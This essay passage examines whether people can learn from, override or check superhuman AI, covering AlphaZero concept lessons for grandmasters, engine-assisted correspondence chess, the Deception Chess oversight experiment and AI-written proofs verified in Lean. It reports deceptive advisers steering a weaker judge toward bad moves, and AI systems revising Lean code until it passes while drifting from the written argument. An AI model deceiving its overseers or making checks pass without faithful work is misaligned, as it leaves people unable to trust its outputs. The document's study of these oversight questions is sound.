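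Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats to improve the placement of White's pieces over the long term. They also measured how it relates to named concepts, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These descriptions are very broad, and nobody, including the researchers, has stated the concept precisely enough for a player to apply it from the description alone.

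The grandmaster nevertheless went from solving none of the concept's four puzzles to solving two of four new ones after the lesson.

### Three phases of puzzles

All four participants were grandmasters, the highest title in chess, and each had held a world championship title of some kind. The published results don't identify them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written McGrath and colleagues' paper, so at least one participant was already familiar with AlphaZero.

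Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move for each puzzle and described their thinking. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines that justified them. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. According to Schut and colleagues' preprint, the grandmasters worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A grandmaster with twelve new puzzles therefore had about ten minutes for each.

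The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and didn't tell the grandmasters which concept each puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move for the right reasons.

The preprint contains only percentages, but the 2025 version also contains the number of puzzles each player solved.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Gain in percentage points |
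|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

The fourth player's final score is uncertain, but the difference hardly affects the total. The preprint gives 44 per cent, which matches 7 of 16. In 2025 the researchers printed 7 of 15 but kept the original gain of 6 points.

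All four improved, but they still missed more than half of the new puzzles after the lesson. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But with eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. At 0.3, the gain would still be significant by the usual standard, though less clearly. The error is larger if a few concepts account for most of the gain. The researchers call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

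### What the grandmasters may have learned

The grandmasters could have improved without learning the concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, since one easy puzzle in a set of four changes the score by 25 percentage points. Practice with such puzzles may also have helped. Or the solutions may have taught the grandmasters to distrust natural moves and look for strange ones, which would help with any puzzle chosen because AlphaZero's move is surprising. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility but think grandmasters are less likely to be affected because they routinely search for hidden ideas.

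A control condition could have settled much of this. When the researchers taught networks, they compared a concept's prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they didn't do this with people. They could have done a similar test without recruiting more grandmasters. A grandmaster assigned four concepts could have studied solutions for two and then taken new puzzles for all four. If scores had risen equally on the two unstudied concepts, the grandmaster would have learned something more general than the concepts.

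*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* expresses doubt that the grandmasters learned much about the concepts themselves. It argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. Provoking a weak pawn move, for example, is a familiar idea, but a player who considers 9.Bg5 without seeing the queen sacrifice four moves later has little reason to prefer it to the natural move. On this view, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves because it calculates better, and its advantage comes partly from the computing power that the researchers wanted to set aside.

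The preprint contains evidence for this view. In some puzzles the grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which Schut and colleagues attributed to overthinking. These players had found the move, and perhaps the idea behind it, but misjudged it against the alternatives.

But the players' weaker calculation can't easily explain why their scores rose, because an hour with AlphaZero's solutions would hardly have improved it. Unless luck, practice or easier puzzles explain the whole gain, the players must have learned something from the solutions, perhaps which lines were worth examining longer. That would be useful, and it would count as reproduction because it carried over to new positions, but it might be much less specific than the concept the researchers meant to teach.

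The researchers didn't test the players again later, so it's also unknown how long the lesson lasted. Nor did they test the concepts outside standard chess, a limit that Lomasov and colleagues mention. The network Lomasov and colleagues studied shows why this could matter. It plays at about 2750 Elo in standard chess, but nearer amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A player who had really grasped one of AlphaZero's ideas might still be able to use it in Chess960.

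The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's main lines, but when those lines didn't cover their own choice, they couldn't use AlphaZero to find out why it was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future participants try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Some evidence from Go supports this, since Korean professionals improved clearly only after they could analyze their own positions with an engine.

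The researchers published all the puzzles, so anyone can analyse AlphaZero's moves with a current engine. But they withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy, so nobody else can tell whether some of the moves they marked wrong were just as good as AlphaZero's.

### Explanations in words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly because they had no reliable way to put the concepts into words. Language models might now be able to explain them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) claims that learning from superhuman models is easier than ever because they can explain their reasoning in English.

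Press and Golubev tested how well language models explain the choices of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. They gave each model positions that arose after Stockfish's preferred move and after a weaker one. The model had to describe a pattern found only in the first group and write it as a short program so a computer could check it on new positions.

Some of these new positions were near misses, which began with the preferred move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. In one example, the pattern "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separated the two original groups, but it was also present in the near miss, so it did not explain why the preferred move was good. The near misses remove the reason for the move's success and leave most of the board unchanged, as moving Black's pawn back to h7 does in AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

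Press and Golubev measured a pattern's accuracy separately on good positions, positions after the weaker move and near misses, and used the lowest of the three as its score. When they simply asked eight language models for patterns, the average scores ranged from 3.1 per cent, for Anthropic's Fable 5, to 17.3 per cent. They then had each model build a collection of patterns by testing its proposals on 200,000 positions, and chose from that collection to explain each move. Average scores rose to between 17.4 and 29.6 per cent, and Fable 5 had the highest.

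These models were explaining another program's choices, so the results don't directly contradict the claim in *AI Finds A Way*. But they show that a model can explain a strong chess move in good English without identifying what makes it strong. A high score means only that a pattern is associated with good positions, not that it caused Stockfish to choose the move.

Fifteen titled chess players also compared pairs of explanations, without knowing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent interval from 49.8 to 71.5. That interval includes 50 per cent, so they may have done no better than guessing. Their choices show which explanation they found more convincing, but nobody tested whether either explanation helped them find a move or notice a bad one.

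Press and Golubev mention another 2026 study that comes closer to testing what people can do with an explanation. Cui and colleagues turned an engine's lines into written plans and tested whether people and language models could use them when the opponent replied differently.

### AlphaZero's choice as the right answer

The grandmasters' results are evidence that they could reproduce AlphaZero's moves, because they found more of them in positions they hadn't seen. The results are also some evidence that the players could predict its moves, since their answers were scored against AlphaZero's. That evidence is limited because every position came from a concept the player had just studied. The researchers also asked the players for the move they would choose, not the one they expected from AlphaZero, so a player who predicted AlphaZero's move but disagreed with it could have lost the point.

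In the preprint, one of the grandmasters calls AlphaZero's pawn move g4 practically "a wrong move". The grandmaster may have meant that the move was bad, or that it was a poor choice for a person who would have to handle the complications. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas people can choose moves that exploit an opponent's limited time or energy. A similar difference arises when chess players override an engine's advice.

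Whichever the grandmaster meant, the study had no way to credit a correct answer that differed from AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues did not restrict the puzzles to positions with a single best move, and they marked equally good alternatives as wrong. If AlphaZero had made a mistake, they would have marked the refutation as wrong too.

For the same reason, the grandmasters' praise is weak evidence of appreciation. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they knew the moves were AlphaZero's, and the researchers hadn't mixed in any bad ones. The queen sacrifice would suit a swap test, because it loses if Black's pawn is moved back to h7, even though the position looks almost the same. Showing grandmasters both versions without labels could also help test whether they spot errors. But Schut and colleagues included no known errors, so their study cannot show whether grandmasters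 who learn AlphaZero's ideas get better at noticing its mistakes.

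## Chess players who override engines or choose between advisers

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas could not get credit for a move better than AlphaZero's. Correspondence chess players can be rewarded for improving on an engine's move, because the result of a game does not depend on any engine's rating of their moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines during games, which can last for years, but the players decide every move themselves and can play something else when they see that the engine is wrong.

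### World championship finals with engines

The final of the 33rd world championship, the latest to finish, ran from November 2022 to August 2025. According to the federation's Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins only because one player, the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title, each having drawn every game except the one against Dronov. By 23 August 2026, 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, and all of them were draws, according to Tani (2026) in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

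Draws were much rarer before engines became strong. The figures below for the first 32 finals come from the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 (26%) | 63 |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 (36%) | 77 |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 (68%) | 34 |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 (75%) | 30 |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 (93%) | 9 |
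| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 (89%) | 15 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 (88%) | 17 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 (93%) | 10 |

Even the few wins in recent finals may have had little to do with better chess. The forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics* points out that one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Without that player's games, 116 draws and 4 wins remain. A member of the US Chess forum ran a couple of the 13 losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player may have lost them for reasons unrelated to the position.

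The draws are good evidence that none of these players can regularly improve on an engine enough to beat an opponent who also has one. If each game in the 33rd final had had even a 2.4 per cent chance of a win, the chance of 126 draws in a row would have been only about 5 per cent.

But people may still be contributing when games are drawn. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well, so a player who corrects an engine's mistake may only save a game that would otherwise have been lost. The table would show the same result for a player who copied every engine move. To tell the two apart, someone would have to enter the same engines, on the same hardware, without people. The federation's remedies for the draws would not supply this comparison. Participants in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* mention a trial tournament with preset openings, which could produce more wins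 but still has a person on each side. ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists a separate division without engines, which would have measured only how people play on their own, among the ideas that failed to win majority support in its rules committee.

### A champion's case for human planning

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, believes that people still contribute. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he describes his new opening moves and long manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

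Edwards's best evidence is an older game, which he describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). On move 21, the engines of the time recommended castling for White. That line leaves White a pawn ahead, but Black can draw the resulting ending by setting up a blockade on the dark squares. Edwards foresaw the blockade and moved his rook to b5 instead, which led to a different ending that he won. If his account is right, he completed every step of a correction: he noticed that the engines' evaluation was wrong, knew why, found a better move and played it.

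In a second game, from 2017, Edwards played a bishop move on move 12 that at first seems to lose a piece. He writes that both people and machines had missed its strength, which becomes clear only four moves later. A month later, former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a different move.

Edwards selected both games himself, and both were played before neural networks transformed chess engines. In *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, a discussion of his title, one participant notes that newer engines quickly refute analysis that once took people dozens of hours. Edwards reports that when he checked his old correspondence games with neural-network engines, almost all contained serious errors. Since he published the moves, anyone can check whether a current engine would find his rook move.

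His example from the 32nd final is less convincing. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards chose an opening that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately and that would let Edwards manoeuvre behind locked pawns. He planned to make Black advance a pawn step by step to b3, then double White's rooks on the other side of the board and break through. It took 37 moves to get the pawn to b5. Edwards believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a pawn move or capture, which would let Osipov claim a draw under the rules of chess. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

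Edwards said in an interview by Carter (2023), *GM Jon Edwards, 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that this game demonstrated that people plan far better than machines. The choice of opening does show how a person can use knowledge about an opponent that an engine doesn't have. But the plan didn't win, and Edwards doesn't compare it with what an engine would have achieved from the same position. He also writes that one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error.

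### The value of a few good interventions

A person could improve an engine's results by choosing better moves than it does only a few times per game. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) measures how much a player gains from secretly using an engine for a few well-chosen moves. Without help, the player with White scores 0.51 on average. One engine move per game raises that to 0.67, two to 0.77, three to 0.85 and four to 0.91. By the Elo formula, one engine move is worth about 115 points and four are worth about 395.

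In that study, however, a stronger program replaces the moves of a weaker player. A person who overrides an engine is usually the weaker player and gains only by knowing which few of the engine's moves are wrong. Otherwise, as in the override inequality, needless overrides can do more harm than the good ones prevent. People therefore have the best chance of improving on an engine in the kinds of positions where they know engines go wrong.

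### Penrose's position

Chess players call one such kind a fortress, a position in which the side with less material has built a barrier that the stronger side can't break. An engine that counts pieces and searches ahead may keep reporting a large advantage, because the stronger side loses nothing within the moves the engine examines. A person may see that the stronger side will never make progress.

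The physicist Roger Penrose published an extreme example in 2017, which Futility Closet reprinted in *Black and White* (2020). White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. By the usual count, Black has 33 points of material and White has 4. White is to move and can draw.

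Black's queen and rooks can't move because Black's own pieces and pawns block them in every direction. All of Black's pawns are blocked too. The king's only empty neighbouring square is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. Only the three bishops can move, and they all travel on dark squares. White's king and pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them. White can keep moving the king from one light square to another until the game is drawn.

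White can still lose by capturing a rook. A white pawn can take either one, but each capture lets Black's queen out. Advancing the pawn from c6 to c7 is also a mistake, because it gives Black's king the square b7 and lets a bishop take the pawn. White must therefore move only the king.

James Tagg, who led the newly founded Penrose Institute, told a newspaper that the puzzle required far too many calculations for even the supercomputers of the day. Chess programmers and users disputed this in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*. One participant pointed out that, with everything else locked, the position amounts to three bishops against a king, which a program can solve completely in about a tenth of a second. Another stepped some way through the moves and back, then had an engine analyse the position. The engine reported an exact draw after examining about four billion positions in less than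 two minutes. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) also found the logic behind the puzzle unconvincing.

An engine can evaluate a position wrongly and still choose the right move. Datta, in *Chess#1244*, writes that every engine will rate Black as winning in Penrose's position, but that an engine playing White will still find the right moves and draw. Someone who understood the fortress would be right to distrust the engine's evaluation but would gain nothing by overriding its moves. Distrust becomes useful earlier in a game, when an engine has to choose whether to steer towards a fortress. For this reason, Edwards would have missed a win by castling on move 21.

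DeepMind researchers used the puzzle in *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of creative play with AlphaZero, and composed variations on it. One adds a fourth dark-squared bishop, which increases Black's lead in material but leaves the position drawn. Another seemed easier than the original, which the researchers took as a hint that stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move, may be easier to grasp than a fortress.

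Engines still misjudged some fortresses in 2025. The Spectator describes a game from that April in which Stockfish, playing White, rated a win as practically certain. Its opponent, the engine Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen on move 47 and set up a fortress that White's queen and rooks could not enter. The magazine's chess column remarks that people can easily see what Stockfish missed. This is plausible once the fortress is on the board, but finding the queen sacrifice is much harder, and another engine found it. Stockfish still won the match, and a later version may handle this position better.

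Programmers may have little reason to remove the weakness. A participant in the *Penrose Puzzle* thread thought that a routine for detecting locked positions would solve the puzzle in a fraction of a second but make an engine weaker overall. If so, engines judged by their results will keep making some errors that a good club player can recognize.

### Deception Chess

Edwards could test an engine's advice against his own expert judgment. People whose advisers are much more skilled than they are often can't do that, and some of the advisers may be lying. Yudkowsky proposed using chess to study this situation, and members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, organised games.

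In this design, a weak player faces a stronger opponent and takes advice from people who are stronger still. At least one adviser is honest and tries to help, while the others try to make the player lose without getting caught. All the advisers may explain their suggestions, and the player makes the final choice. As in debate between AI systems, the hope is that an honest adviser can expose bad advice well enough for a weaker judge to reject it.

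*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) analyses the first game, in which the opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. Zane was the honest adviser and the other two were deceptive. Someone else had assigned these roles at random and told the advisers privately. Because the deceptive advisers outnumbered the honest one, the player couldn't safely follow the majority and had to judge the arguments.

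The deceptive advisers also had to be careful. In one game, a dishonest adviser suggested moving the king to h1, and the player and both other advisers immediately criticized the move. One of those two advisers was also dishonest, so criticizing a bad move didn't prove that an adviser was honest.

Participants disagreed about how closely the games should resemble reliance on AI. The player could have learned whom to trust by watching the advisers play each other, but the organisers ruled this out because people may not get such a trial with a dangerous system. One participant argued that advisers shouldn't use engines either, since they wouldn't understand the reasons for the moves they recommended. One player also needed help with chess notation during the opening, which suggests that a player could lose by misunderstanding honest advice rather than by being deceived.

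When the opponent is stronger than the player, a win suggests that the player recognised enough good advice, but a loss is hard to interpret because the player would probably have lost anyway. One commenter therefore suggested trying an opponent weaker than the player. A loss would then be stronger evidence that bad advice had done harm.

A single game can't establish how often players can pick out honest advice. Even five wins in a row would be compatible with a true winning rate of only 55 per cent. A useful experiment would need many games with different players, and a comparison group with only honest advisers.

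Choosing between advisers could be difficult even if nobody lied. Another proposal would have a player choose between moves from two engines of different strength, rated perhaps 1800 and 2100, or 2700 and 3300. The person who suggested it worried that they would side with the weaker engine because its moves would look more like their own. If so, people would tend to reject a better adviser's advice when it differed most from what they would have done, and lose much of its benefit.

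Edwards's rook move is evidence that an expert could spot and correct an error by the engines of the time, and fortresses show that people can recognise one kind of wrong evaluation. Neither shows how often experts improve on a current engine's move when they override it. Measuring that would take a blind test with both sound and faulty engine moves.

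## Mathematical proofs that are checked before they are understood

Chess players who doubt an engine's advice can only ask for a longer search or wait for the result of the game. Mathematicians have a better way to settle doubts, because a simple program can check whether each step of a sufficiently detailed proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and computers confirmed several of the proofs before anyone could fully explain them.

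### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for stating and proving theorems so precisely that a computer can check them. Authors can write in large steps, for example by telling Lean to simplify an equation. Lean breaks these down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any is invalid. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so an AI system can try thousands of arguments that fail and keep the one that passes.

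When a proof passes, its formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, which are its basic assumptions, unless the kernel has a bug. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, as the American Institute of Mathematics does to state unsolved problems in Lean without proofs. An author could also add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom and gap that a theorem depends on. Most work needs only three standard axioms.

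The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant, or whether the theorem is worth having.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. One way to state this is that for every number N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (q − p)² ≤ 4. Because of the square, it doesn't matter which prime is larger. Two primes above 2 can't differ by 1, so p and q must differ by 2.

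Suppose the author enters this in Lean with p and q as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean by convention gives 0 when a larger number is subtracted from a smaller one. The proof is then trivial. Euclid showed that there is always a larger prime, so there is a prime q above N and a prime p above q. Then q − p = 0, and 0² ≤ 4. For N = 100, q could be 113 and p could be 127, even though they differ by 14. Lean correctly accepts this proof because the formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement isn't the twin prime conjecture.

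A reviewer could find this without reading the proof. Changing the 4 to a 0 should make the statement false, since two different primes can't have a difference of 0, yet the same proof still passes. Writing q = p + 2 instead repairs the statement, and the easy proof then fails.

Such mistakes do happen. In the Lean community's chat archive, someone who made an earlier claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, admits to not fully understanding how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs.

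### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof by an unreleased system and a version in Lean. The search took about 88 hours and the Lean version another 17, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

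The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have settled the two that amount to a disproof. In OpenAI's result, a smooth outside force drives the fluid. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed that a flow can break down with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked that claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported it. The two theorems are different, and people can't use a proof checker to decide which one matters more.

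The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the September result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But anyone who wants to know why the flow breaks down will turn to the written proof, which the check covers only if the Lean code contains the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the argument in the code differs from the written one.

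The first example is a bad school-level proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When a user asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean code, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

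OpenAI's Lean code departs from its written proof in a similar way. One written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. Both arguments rely on a sum over a two-dimensional grid, but the terms shrink with the cube of the distance from the centre in the written argument and with the fourth power in the Lean argument. Both sums are finite, so the mismatch doesn't suggest that the written lemma is false, but the Lean check doesn't confirm it. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

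Bastounis and colleagues blame how AI systems produce these translations. The system revises its Lean code until the code passes, and nothing tests whether the reasoning has stayed the same. They make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but Lean has not checked the written proof they are trying to follow. At a Royal Society meeting in October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

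Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still compare a single paper with its code. ChatGPT took just over three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches, once the researchers had told it which passage to examine. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes blueprints, which map all the formalised statements and how they depend on one another. Authors can use them to make the comparison easier. *Unit* (2026) recommends giving each lemma or step in the text its own counterpart in the code, though people would still have to judge whether the counterparts match.

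### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, along with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had written them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

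Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported soon after the release that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI acknowledged that results without one could contain errors, promised quick corrections and said it would add more Lean proofs. It had made a stronger commitment on a smaller release that summer, when it took responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for the correctness of ten results whose proofs it had helped to formalise.

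The first corrections to the October collection came the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the collection, but the error rate was still unknown because people had hardly begun to read the rest. A faithful translation into Lean would have exposed the wrong sign. But an AI system that only had to make the code pass might have corrected the sign in the code and left it wrong in the manuscript.

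Some manuscripts are hard even for specialists to follow. The mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read one about a problem he had long found interesting. He said he would have rejected it at once for being so unclear if a journal had sent it to him for review. Lee's account appears in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the major results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That answer is little evidence against the manuscript, since a weaker model may reject an argument merely because it can't follow it.

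OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and some summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts. The group had not endorsed the findings at the time, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By early December, no one outside OpenAI seems to have systematically reviewed the collection.

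### Two theorems nobody can fully explain

On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had solved the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof is meant to show that the theory makes mathematical sense. Five outside physicists compared the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, with the official problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists "do not claim to fully understand" it and didn't release it with the code. They had checked the statement themselves and relied on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

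Ten days later Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the inputs for which the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the number of primes up to a given number stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it.

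Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, figures that come from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Someone who read one line per second without a break would need 201 days. The community around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in one day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

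- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first check is especially reassuring because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He also tested whether he could use the result to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.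 A badly formulated version would probably fail this test, just as the false twin-prime statement fails when the 4 becomes a 0.

Alpöge's theorem also supports one of the headline claims in OpenAI's October collection, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this claim, but OpenAI's own argument for it could still contain a mistake.

Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps that he hadn't yet mastered. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he warned in a footnote that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". He later wrote that the code "is full of garbage", although it compiles. He has promised to write the argument out properly, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods. According to International Business Times'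 *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

### A program short enough to read

FunSearch, an earlier AI system, produced a result that people could learn from directly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In FunSearch, a language model writes short programs, a computer scores them, and the model receives the best ones as examples for its next attempts.

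The researchers tried FunSearch on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set. In eight dimensions the record was 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set with 512. A computer can quickly check that no three of the points are on a line, so people didn't have to understand the program to accept the result.

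But the researchers could read FunSearch's code. While studying a program that builds a related structure in twelve dimensions, they noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group made no difference. They then had FunSearch look only for structures with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller. The largest cap sets in n dimensions were already known to grow at least about as fast as 2.2180ⁿ. FunSearch had raised the base to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202.

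The researchers used something they learned from one output to get a better one. This is good evidence that they appreciated part of what made the program work. It is weaker evidence of reproduction, because FunSearch still did the searching and they may not have known why the symmetry helped. Mathematicians could learn from Alpöge's proof in the same way, but someone first has to find its ideas in 17 million lines of code.

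### Whether a checked proof is enough

Mathematicians have disagreed since 1976 about proofs that nobody can read. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, then ruled out those arrangements with computer calculations that no person could go through in full.

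The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's use of a computer changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and see that it is right. Nobody had done that with Appel and Haken's calculations, so people who believed the theorem were relying on the machine and its program to work correctly. Tymoczko compared this to relying on a physics experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only a way to check it, so using a computer changes how people check proofs but not what a proof is.

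Proof assistants have strengthened Teller's side. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean, which largely removed the worry about mistakes in the original programs. Tymoczko's point still applies to the Riemann proof, since belief in it depends on computers running properly. But when several independent checkers agree, very little doubt remains. Maynard told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof. Many proofs that people have read and accepted probably deserve less confidence than that.

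The geometer William Thurston had a different objection. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. He thought that the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that mathematics was reliable mainly because mathematicians think carefully about ideas, not because they check formal arguments. Lean has weakened the claim about reliability, since people now trust the Riemann proof because of a formal check, but it doesn't affect his view of what mathematics is for.

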